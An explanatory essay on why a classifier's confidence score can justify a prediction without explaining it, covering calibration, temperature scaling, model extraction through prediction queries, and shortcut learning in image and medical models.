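# Justifying a prediction without explaining it: what a confidence score tells the user and what it leaves out

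## What it means to justify a prediction rather than explain it

In machine learning, explaining a prediction means describing how the model arrived at it, while justifying it means giving someone grounds for accepting it. People hardly separate the two in ordinary speech. *Asking Why in AI* notes that they commonly define an explanation as a reason or justification for an action or belief. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, have needed the distinction because someone can have grounds for believing a model's prediction without knowing how the model works. A common reference for the distinction is a workshop survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*.

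Suppose a lender's model reads a loan application, predicts that the applicant will repay, and reports 90% confidence. The loan officer can use that score as a reason to believe the prediction. If the lender has checked the score against past loans, it means that about nine in ten applicants with that score repaid. But the score doesn't show how the model reached its prediction. The model may have relied mainly on the applicant's income or on their postcode, and the screen would show 90% either way.

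A *prediction* is whatever a model outputs about a case, even if it doesn't concern the future, such as the label "spider" on a photograph. A *classifier* is a model that picks its prediction from a fixed list of classes, here "will repay" and "will not repay". A *confidence score* is a number that accompanies a prediction and is meant to express how likely it is to be correct. The *decision process* is the computation that led to a particular output, together with the input features it used, such as income or postcode. An *explanation* is an account of the decision process, and it is wrong if the model did not work that way. A *justification* gives grounds for accepting the prediction and need not describe the decision process.

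Wolfram, the software company, illustrates confidence scores with a toy classifier that labels vehicles as cars or trucks by weight. For a vehicle of 2.7 tons it returns about 60% for car and about 40% for truck, and at 1.6 tons its confidence is much higher. Wolfram calls these probabilities the "belief" of the classifier and recommends using them to decide whether to trust a classification, which means using them as a justification. A user also knows that this classifier decides by weight, but only from the description of the model. If the classifier used forty features, a score of 60% would not show which of them led to the classification.

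*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that sort short user requests into categories, measures the gap between justifying a prediction and explaining it. It uses occlusion, which means deleting a word, running the model again, and seeing how far the probability of the decision falls. One Portuguese request received its category with probability 0.997, and the single word "horária" accounted for 0.995 of that, so changing the word changed the decision. Another request, for notifications about calendar events, received its category with probability 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the outcome. A user who saw only the two scores would not know that the first decision depended on one word and the second did not.

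The audit also deleted words in order of importance from 1,000 requests and compared the probability of each decision with how quickly the decision collapsed. The rank correlation ranged from −0.38 to +0.25 across four combinations of model and language. With a correlation that weak, and of varying sign, a user could not even infer from a high score whether the evidence was concentrated or spread out. (Occlusion has a blind spot of its own. It ranks words by deleting them singly, and so misses evidence that several words carry redundantly, which is how the audit reads the calendar request.)

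### Biran and Cotton's definitions

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, Miller (2018) reports two definitions from Biran and Cotton. *Interpretability* is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A *justification* conveys why a decision is good, but does not necessarily aim to describe how the decision was actually made. Interpretability depends on the observer, so the same lending model may be interpretable to a statistician and opaque to a loan officer. Miller treats interpretability and explainability as the same property. An observer can come to understand a decision through an explanation, or because the model was built to make its decisions easier to understand.

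Other readers of Biran and Cotton report the wording differently. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, attach the phrase about understanding the cause of a decision to "explainability". *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that Biran and Cotton call a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations, and credits Miller with adapting the definition. The difference matters somewhat because a person can understand how a system operates in general without understanding why it produced a particular output. But Sokol and Flach agree with Miller that a justification may communicate why a decision is correct without giving the exact logic behind it.

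*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023) separates interpretability from explainability, which Miller treats as the same. It calls a system interpretable when a reasonably skilled user can understand how its output follows from its input without further help, and explainable when the output comes with an automatically generated text or display that has the form of an explanation. The second definition is weak because something can have the form of an explanation and still be false.

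Whether a bare confidence score of 90% justifies a prediction depends on the definition of justification. Under the stricter definition in Muralidharan and Savulescu's *All you need is…. justification* (2026), an algorithm is justifiable if it can provide understanding of why its decision is correct. The score doesn't meet this requirement, because it conveys only that the decision is probably good. Sokol and Flach summarise a looser definition from Biran's work with Kathleen McKeown, in which an explanation answers how a system arrives at its prediction and a justification conveys why we should believe that the prediction is correct. A good record on past predictions scored at 90% is a reason to believe the next one with that score. In that sense, and probably only in that sense, a classification probability justifies a prediction without explaining it.

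"Justification" has other meanings in law and ethics. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses it only for the reasons someone outwardly gives for a result after reaching it. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) use it only for a description of norms and values.

*Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) points out that a justification, being separate from the decision process, does not require *faithfulness*, the degree to which an account of a model's decision matches what the model computed. This is convenient for the lender, which can check a model's record without anyone understanding how the model works, but it also leaves room for abuse. Miller observes that if an explanation is meant to win a person's trust, persuading her that the decision is correct could matter more than conveying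 its true cause, and a less likely but more convincing account might serve better. This conflicts with the listener's aim, which is to understand the decision.

Unlike an explanation, a justification doesn't have to describe the computation accurately, but it still needs good grounds. The loan officer's 90% is a bad ground if only six in ten such applicants repay.

The two kinds of failure call for different checks. The lender can test the 90% by counting repayments, but someone has to examine or probe the model to find out which features it used. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues similarly that when language models predict and account for choices, predicting a choice correctly, producing a plausible rationale for it, and identifying why it occurred are separate achievements. Evidence for either of the first two does not establish the third. NIST (2021),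 the US standards institute, also separates explanation from confidence in its four principles for explainable AI, and a system could satisfy either of the two relevant principles while violating the other. One requires explanations to reflect correctly the process that generated the output. The other requires the system to operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

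Psychology gives another reason why a probability makes a poor explanation. Miller's main findings from the social sciences include that citing probabilities works less well than citing causes, and that a statistical generalisation leaves people unsatisfied unless it comes with its own causal explanation. People also ask "why" with a contrast in mind. An applicant whom the lender has turned down wants to know why it refused her rather than accepted her, and she cannot learn from a 70% probability of default what separates her file from a successful one.

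### Expert systems and the rule nobody defended

An explanation can also fail to justify, a problem that builders of AI systems met decades before Biran and Cotton wrote. Expert systems, the dominant decision aids of the late twentieth century, held specialists' knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". MYCIN, Edward Shortliffe's medical expert system of the 1970s, could answer a question about a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, describes the goal of that generation as putting a system's internal goals and strategies into words. Such an account was almost guaranteed to be faithful, because the rules it listed were the ones the system had applied.

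Suppose a lending system of the period contained the rule "if the applicant has moved house three times in two years, refuse". The printout shows that the rule fired, but not why moving house should bear on repayment, or whether the rule holds for soldiers, who move on orders. The specialist who supplied the rule may have had good answers, but the rule does not contain them. According to *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility* (2020), explanations of this type required knowledge of the system's design, and the systems could not justify the rationale behind a decision. William Swartout built his program XPLAIN, published in 1983, because reciting a rule does not show why the rule is sound. His work was among the first to stress justification alongside explanation.

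An invented dialogue in Miller's survey shows the same difficulty. A program has labelled a picture as a spider, and a person asks why it did not choose beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. Later the person asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs. The person is now asking about the grounds for the rule, not about the picture, and the program replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". How well this supports the rule depends on who labelled the data and how carefully.

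With rule-based systems, the gap between explaining a prediction and justifying it was often small. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, argue that it was often enough to show how such a system had reached its conclusion, because users could follow the rules and judge the prediction for themselves. A doctor, for example, could use her medical knowledge to assess a medical rule. Most machine learning models are complex and quantitative, and Biran and McKeown think it unreasonable to expect people without training in machine learning, even experts in the subject of the prediction, to understand how a model works, however transparently someone presents it. So an accurate account of a model's computation doesn't necessarily justify the prediction to its user.

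The argument concerns lay users and weakens as the user's training grows. Sokol and Flach point out that a linear model, which adds up weighted features, is transparent if it has a reasonable number of them, and that a person with the right background in machine learning and in the subject can reason from it to an understanding. That person may still get an explanation and a justification together. Biran and McKeown also tie justification to the model. They propose a short plain-language text about the evidence that led to the prediction, and they want the user to understand why the system produced the prediction before she agrees with it.

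Mueller and colleagues relay an observation by the computer scientist Ed Felten that people may understand how an algorithm works, but still want it justified by showing how it is consistent with a legal or moral code.

### Four combinations

A prediction can therefore come with a justification, an explanation, both or neither. The loan officer's 90% is a justification alone. The best-known tools for providing an explanation alone are methods such as LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME fits a simple model to a complicated model's behaviour near a single prediction, so that a person can see which features mattered there. The paper tested several uses of LIME, including identifying why a classifier should not be trusted. If LIME showed the lender that the 90% came mostly from the typeface on the applicant's payslip, the loan officer would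 trust the prediction less because they understood it better.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) aimed at something close to both justification and explanation. Their system has a generator that selects short, coherent pieces of the input text and an encoder that makes the prediction from those pieces alone. A reader can judge whether the selected words support the prediction, and she knows that the encoder received no others. The explanation is only partial because it leaves out why the generator chose these words and how the encoder weighed them. A bare label provides neither a justification nor a partial explanation, and Biran and McKeown rate a black box with no justification as even worse than a transparent model that its users cannot follow.

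The entries in the table below are less fixed than they look. A list of the rules that fired may justify a diagnosis to a doctor but not to her patient, and a confidence score no longer belongs in the upper row if the number is wrong.

| | Explains how the model arrived at the prediction | Does not explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives grounds to accept the prediction | The words from which the encoder of Lei and colleagues made its prediction, where a reader agrees that they support it | "Will repay, 90%", where about nine in ten such applicants do repay |
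| Gives no grounds to accept it | A LIME analysis that traces "will repay" to the typeface on a payslip | "Will repay", with no score and no reasons |

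## How a classifier computes its confidence score and what the score leaves out

The classifier produces the 90% on the loan officer's screen by reducing a whole application to one number. For a simple model, the calculation is short enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows where the reasons for the prediction are lost.

### From the application to the score

A classifier works on numbers, so the lender first describes each application by a set of numerical features. Income is already a number, but a postcode isn't a quantity, so it is common to give each possible postcode its own feature, which equals 1 if the applicant lives there and 0 otherwise. For a piece of text, the features may be counts of each word.

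*Logistic regression* is among the simplest classifiers that report a probability. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the intercept. Training sets the weights and the intercept so that the model gives high probabilities to the correct labels of past cases. The total is the *logit*, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. For two features x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ and intercept b, the logit is

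z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

Each product, such as w₁x₁, is the contribution of one feature to the logit. The *sigmoid* function then converts the logit into a number between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here exp(−z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −z. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a logit of 2.2 gives 0.90, and a logit of −2.2 gives 0.10. The curve flattens towards its ends, so doubling the logit from 2.2 to 4.4 raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.99.

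With more than two classes, the model computes one logit for each class and converts them all with the *softmax* function. The probability of class i among n classes is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Suppose the lender's classifier predicts whether an applicant will repay on time, repay late or default, and the logits for these outcomes are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same three probabilities, because only the differences between the logits matter. With two classes, softmax gives the same result as applying the sigmoid to the difference between the two logits.

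A neural network ends in the same way but transforms its inputs first. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a non-linear function, and the last layer produces the logits. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a small network of this kind as a softmax regression on transformed inputs. The final weighted sum therefore combines mixtures of income and postcode that the network formed in training, rather than income and postcode themselves, and these mixtures often have no name.

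Once the model has its probabilities, a separate rule determines the label. The most common rule is to choose the class with the highest probability, as Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) note in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. A lender could instead, for example, approve only applicants who score above 0.80.

Other models compute confidence differently. A *decision tree* sorts cases by a sequence of questions, such as whether the applicant earns more than a certain amount, and its confidence reflects the share of training cases on the same path that had the predicted label. A *random forest* trains many trees on varied samples of the data and may report the share of trees that agree. If 90 out of 100 trees predict that the applicant will repay, the score is 0.90. Some implementations average the trees' probabilities instead. A loan officer who sees 90% cannot tell whether it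 is a share of past cases, a share of trees or the output of a sigmoid.

Even someone who knows the formula may be unsure what the number refers to. Suppose a classifier gives an online comment a probability of 0.60 for "hateful". This could mean that about six in ten predictions with that score are correct, or that about six in ten people would apply the label to this comment. Baan and colleagues found that researchers read the same probabilities in both ways. They add that most models train on a single label per example and have no mechanism for representing uncertainty about their own correctness. The scores may still match the frequency of correct predictions, a property called calibration, but someone has to test this on data.

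### Two models with the same score

Suppose the lender's model uses only two features. Income equals 1 if the applicant earns more than a set amount, and postcode equals 1 if she lives in an area where most past borrowers repaid. Our applicant has a 1 for both. Model A has a weight of 2.2 on income and 0 on postcode, and model B has these weights swapped. Neither has an intercept. Both models compute a logit of 2.2 for her and report a confidence of 0.90.

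If her postcode changes to 0 and her income stays the same, Model A still computes 2.2 and reports 0.90, but Model B computes 0 and reports 0.50, which is no better than chance. She would surely want to know which model the lender uses, but she can't find out from the original 0.90.

The same thing can happen within a single model. Model C gives both features a weight of 2.2. An applicant with a good income and a bad postcode gets 0.90 because of her income. Another applicant, with a low income and a good postcode, gets 0.90 because of where he lives, so the loan officer sees the same score for both.

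| Model | Weight on income | Weight on postcode | Score with both features at 1 | Score with postcode at 0 | Score with income at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| B | 0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Information about each feature's contribution is lost when the model adds the contributions together. The sigmoid step can be reversed, since a probability p corresponds to exactly one logit, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), which for 0.90 is 2.2. But for an applicant with a 1 for both features, every model without an intercept whose two weights add up to 2.2 gives a score of 0.90. The weights could be 1.1 and 1.1, or 5 for income and −2.8 for postcode. In the second model, the postcode lowered her score, and changing it to 0 would raise the score to 0.99. A score of 0.90 therefore doesn't show whether the postcode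 helped, hurt or made no difference.

With d features, the model has d + 1 unknowns (the weights and the intercept), but one score supplies only one equation, so infinitely many models fit it. A neural network has far more unknowns, so one score leaves even more undetermined. The score alone is therefore not enough to work out the decision process or answer a "what if" question, since models that give this applicant the same score could give her different scores if she moved.

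The argument assumes that the user has only the score. If the loan officer also had the application and model B's weights, she could see that the postcode contributed all of the 2.2. But the explanation would then come from the weights, and she could calculate the 0.90 herself.

Decision trees are an odd exception. Tramèr and colleagues observed that a tree's confidence values are often precise enough to identify a path through the tree almost uniquely. Someone with a diagram of the tree could look up a score of, say, 0.8973 and find the questions that led to it. Here too, the explanation is in the diagram, and the score only identifies which path to look up.

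### What many scores reveal

The best objection to the argument is that a user can collect more than one score. The loan officer could tell A from B by changing the postcode and running the models again, without seeing any weights. Perhaps enough confidence scores together do reveal the decision process.

For logistic regression, undoing the sigmoid turns each score into a linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept. Tramèr and colleagues show that for a model with d features, d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient to recover all of them, as long as the inputs are linearly independent, so that no equation follows from the others. Our lender's models have two features, so three queries are enough.

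For an applicant who has 0 for both features, models A and B both give a score of 0.50. This is a logit of 0, so neither model has an intercept. When income is 1 and postcode is 0, model A gives 0.90, a logit of 2.2, so its weight on income is 2.2. Model B still gives 0.50, so its weight on income is 0. When income is 0 and postcode is 1, model A gives 0.50 and model B gives 0.90, so their weights on postcode are 0 and 2.2 respectively. The three scores from each model determine its intercept and both weights, although the first score alone does not distinguish the two models.

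The queries can also be real cases. A loan officer who knew that the model was a logistic regression could solve the same equations if she had kept the features and scores of enough ordinary applicants.

A collection of confidence scores contains a great deal of information about how a model works. Tramèr and colleagues developed an attack that uses these scores to copy confidential models whose predictions companies sell. They tested it on models they had trained themselves. Copying a two-class logistic regression took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. Small neural networks with a single hidden layer of 20 units took 5,410 queries on average to copy with more than 99.9% agreement. When the service returned only labels, copying some of the models took up to 100 times as many queries.

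Copying a model does not always explain it, though. The recovered weights of model B show how it makes decisions, because the model only multiplies and adds. A copied neural network predicts the same outputs as the original but is just as hard to understand. It may also compute them differently, since different weights can produce nearly the same outputs.

Methods for explaining complex models therefore need less than a full copy of the model. Occlusion needs only the scores before and after each deletion. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs many more scores. It divides the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes copies of the case with random words deleted or random patches greyed out, and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally, it fits a linear model to the resulting scores, counting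 copies that resemble the original more heavily and allowing only a limited number of parts to have nonzero weights. These weights serve as the explanation. In effect, LIME treats the complex model as if it were a logistic-style model near one case, and recovers its weights from repeated scores.

How faithful the result is depends on how well the simple model fits. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this on classifiers restricted to at most ten features per case, so that they knew which features mattered. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This is good evidence for simple classifiers but weaker evidence for a large neural network, where nobody has a list of the true features to compare against. They also concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier behaves very non-linearly even close to the case. Some features also can't be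 expressed as parts of the input. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tone, greying out patches won't reveal that.

Occlusion can understate the importance of features that provide redundant evidence, as it does in Model C. An applicant with a 1 for both features scores 0.99. Removing either her income or her postcode lowers the score to 0.90, so occlusion assigns each feature a drop of 0.09. Yet removing both lowers the score by 0.49. Comparing logits solves the problem in Model C, because each feature adds 2.2 to the logit regardless of the other feature's value. In a neural network, however, the features may interact in the logits as well.

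Altering a model's inputs shows how its output depends on them but may miss what happens in between. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied an image model's attention heads, which determine how much each patch of an image influences the rest of the computation. One of the model's 144 heads attended mainly to the corner of the image, where hospitals stamp text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. They then switched off the same head in a version of the model that other developers had trained to diagnose chest diseases. The predicted label changed in 5% of the images, and about as often in images where the head had favoured the corner as in the others. Switching off three heads together changed the label in 10%, again with no difference between the two groups.

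Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model has a mechanism for reading the stamps that tests of its output can't detect. But the result is equally consistent with the diagnosis not depending on the stamps. They reject this explanation because erasing the text changed where the head attended, which is evidence about the head and not about the diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against this kind of inference because a model may contain information about the hospital or scanner without relying on it. Testing whether a prediction depends on the stamp still requires changing the stamp and checking the prediction.

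A single score therefore doesn't explain a prediction, but someone who can query the classifier often enough and knows how to interpret the scores can work out an explanation. The loan officer usually can't do this, because she sees only one score per applicant and few lenders would let her submit the same person three times with different postcodes.

### Confident predictions on the wrong grounds

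The difference between models A and B matters because training doesn't ensure that a model relies on sensible features. Training rewards high probabilities for the correct labels, so any feature that correlates with a label in the training data helps, even if it has no real connection to what the label describes. Researchers call a feature without that connection *spurious*, and they call relying on it *shortcut learning*.

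Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained such a model. They chose 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then trained a logistic regression on features that an image network extracted from the photographs. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

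Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning then saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next, they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the patches behind each prediction, and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

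The experiment was small and had no comparison group, and answering the same questions twice may itself have made some students more suspicious. The students also saw two well-chosen errors, and almost half had guessed that snow might be a factor before seeing any explanation. The snow would have been harder to suspect if all ten predictions had been correct. The paper describes the students as judging predictions and doesn't mention confidence scores, so we can't tell from the experiment how a score would have affected their trust. The experiment does show that an explanation can expose a flaw that more than half of a trained audience had missed.

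*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports an unintended flaw. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it.) The study compared two image classifiers on a public benchmark of photographs: an older type of model, called a Fisher vector classifier, and a neural network. They performed almost equally on the class "horse", with average precision, a measure of how well the scores rank the right images first, of 80.45% and 81.60%. To find out why, the study used a method that traces the output back through the model and divides it among the pixels. The pixels' shares add up to the score, so the method shows the individual contributions that the total hides.

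Most of the neural network's score came from the horse and its rider. In some images, most of the Fisher vector classifier's score came from a tag in the bottom left corner, a line of text giving the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had one. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from one of these photographs, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. The two classifiers are a real example of models like A and B, which get nearly the same results on the same task but use different features.

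The Fisher vector classifier also resembles model C. A cluster analysis of its horse predictions found four strategies: detecting a horse and rider, detecting hurdles and other show-jumping surroundings, detecting the tag in upright pictures, and detecting the tag in wide pictures. Any of these strategies could produce the same "horse" score. The neural network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue strips that the software had added at the edges to make the pictures square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected the images by hand.

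Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags, and testing on held-out photographs couldn't have helped, because these had tags too. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often share the spurious correlations of the training data, so accuracy stays high for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Its accuracy was 94.0% on held-out posts from the same newsgroups but 57.3% on web pages from elsewhere. Its evidence included the word "Posting", which came from the message headers and appeared almost only in posts on atheism. A version trained without many of these accidental words scored 88.6% on the newsgroups and 69.0% on the web pages, so someone who chose between the two by their newsgroup results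 would have picked the one that did worse on the web pages.

In medicine, the equivalent of the source tag is often a sign of which hospital the image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two institutions, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients by institution alone achieved 0.861 on the new images from Mount Sinai and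 NIH.

Zech and colleagues trained a second network to recognise where an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the two institutions. Heatmaps of its predictions highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Because the heatmaps come from this second network, they don't prove that the pneumonia detector relied on the token, as people sometimes claim. The token was also not necessary for recognising the institution, since most regions of the image were enough to identify it.

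A further experiment comes closer to showing that the pneumonia detectors relied on the difference between institutions. Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients in which pneumonia was equally common overall but spread differently between the two institutions. When both had the same rate, the trained network scored 0.739 on new images from the two institutions and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, so that the institution itself helped predict the disease, the network scored 0.899 on new images from the two institutions but only 0.641 on those from Indiana. Indiana had just 39 images with pneumonia, so the Indiana figures are rough, but the gap is large.

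Newer models have the same problem. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that predictions which are right for the wrong reasons are widespread in models trained without labels, which underlie many current systems. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied a shortcut in detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, that Zech and colleagues had already warned about. Doctors treat the condition with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on the X-ray. A classifier can learn to rely on the tube, which makes its confidence scores highest for patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated.

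Kina and Petersen built the correlation into their training data, so that 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of those without one had no drain. The neural network reached an AUC of 0.995 on test patients whose drain and disease went together, but only 0.23, far worse than guessing, when the sick patients had no drain and the healthy ones did. In about three quarters of the possible pairs in that second test, it gave the healthy patient with a drain a higher score for collapsed lung than the sick patient without one. Each test set had only 100 images, and the researchers had exaggerated the correlation on purpose, so the figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in hospitals. They do show that a network can come to depend heavily on a feature that nobody intended it to use.

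A confidence score may not reveal a classifier's errors. Kina and Petersen built a classifier on a recent medical image model, which they left unchanged. The classifier was over-confident about patients with a drain and under-confident about patients without one. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) hypothesizes that a model relying on an easy shortcut will be more confident than a good model that uses clinical features, because clinical features are harder to detect. If so, a user who preferred the more confident of two models would tend to choose the one that relies on the shortcut.

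Kina and Petersen trace the miscalibration to training. When a network learns to give patients with a chest drain a high probability of collapsed lung, its score accurately reflects how common the disease was among such patients in its training data. In a hospital with the same mix of patients, those scores could pass a test against the actual diagnoses even though they depend on the drain.

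## When a confidence score is a good reason to believe a prediction

A confidence score is a good reason to believe a prediction only if such scores have matched the outcomes of past cases. The property to check is *calibration*. A score is calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence p, a share p is correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as

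P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Here Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the true label and P̂ is the confidence score. No lender can verify the equation exactly, because few applicants receive precisely the same score. Researchers instead sort the predictions into bins, such as all those with scores between 0.85 and 0.95, and compare each bin's average score with its share of correct predictions. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

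ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a lender checks 200 predictions. It gave 100 of them a score of 0.9, and 80 of these were right. It gave the other 100 a score of 0.6, and 60 were right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

For an applicant with a score of 0.9, the relevant figure is the gap of 0.10, not the average of 0.05. The ECE can also miss errors within a bin. If predictions at 0.85 are right 95% of the time, and an equal number at 0.95 are right 85% of the time, a bin that holds both has an average score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 90%. Its gap is zero, even though the predictions with the higher score are less accurate. Small samples also make calibration hard to judge. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, a group of ten loans scored at 0.90 will have eight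 or fewer repayments about a quarter of the time.

### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants repay and its model reports "will repay, 0.80" for every one of them. The score is perfectly calibrated. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this is true of any classifier that always reports the base rate, the overall frequency of the outcome. The score is a good reason to expect that about 80 of the next 100 applicants will repay. But it doesn't help the lender decide which of them should get a loan, because applicants who will default get the same score as everyone else.

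This model's scores lack *discrimination*, the ability to rank correct predictions above incorrect ones. A model can also have discrimination without calibration. Suppose it gave 0.99 to every correct prediction and 0.98 to every incorrect one. A user who knew this could separate them perfectly, but a user who trusted a prediction because it scored 0.98 would be wrong every time.

The ECE measures only calibration. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure discrimination, which is whether a model's more confident predictions are more often correct. In the same researchers' earlier study of cervical cell images, a correction to the scores cut the ECE by 85 to 95% for every type of model they tested but left discrimination unchanged. The correction therefore wouldn't have helped a laboratory decide which slides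 to send to a specialist as its least certain.

### Changing the confidence and keeping the prediction

The correction in that study was *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax or sigmoid step. Confidence falls when T is above 1 and rises when it is below 1. Our applicant's logit was 2.2, which gave a score of 0.90. With T = 2, the logit becomes 1.1 and the score becomes 0.75. The predicted label is still "will repay", because dividing by a positive number never changes which class has the highest logit.

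The lender chooses T using past cases held out of training. The penalty for each case is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and the lender picks the temperature with the lowest average penalty. Suppose three in four applicants with a logit of 2.2 repay. At a score of 0.90, the average penalty for this group is 0.65, and at 0.75 it is 0.56, the lowest possible.

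Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that among corrections that multiply the logits by a table of weights and add constants, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes a predicted label. The others can raise one class's score above another's. Mattei and Loureiro also warn that if the model made no mistakes on the cases used for the correction, the penalty keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, and every score approaches 100%. If the model made no mistakes because the sample was small, the correction makes it more overconfident.

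The correction can change a decision even though the label stays the same. A lender that approves only applicants above 0.80 would have approved ours before the correction and would refuse her afterwards. The correction lowers the scores of models A and B from 0.90 to 0.75 without changing how they reach the label. A still relies entirely on her income and B on her postcode. The lender therefore has a better justification for the prediction but knows no more about how the model reached it.

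### How well calibrated classifiers are

Modern interest in calibration dates largely from the paper by Guo and colleagues. In 2005, researchers found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. By 2017, networks were much more accurate but overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) typically between 4% and 10%. One of the worst, a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes, had an ECE of 16.53%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fitted a table of weights, instead raised it to 25.49% because there were too many weights for so few examples.

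Guo and colleagues think training is part of the cause of overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still lower its training penalty by becoming more confident about them. In one of their experiments, the network's probability estimates got worse late in training, which raised the penalty on new images even as the error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

Current classifiers are not necessarily overconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several newer image models are underconfident on the kind of images they trained on. ConvNeXt, for example, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. The more accurate model therefore had the less reliable raw scores. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for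 ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer.

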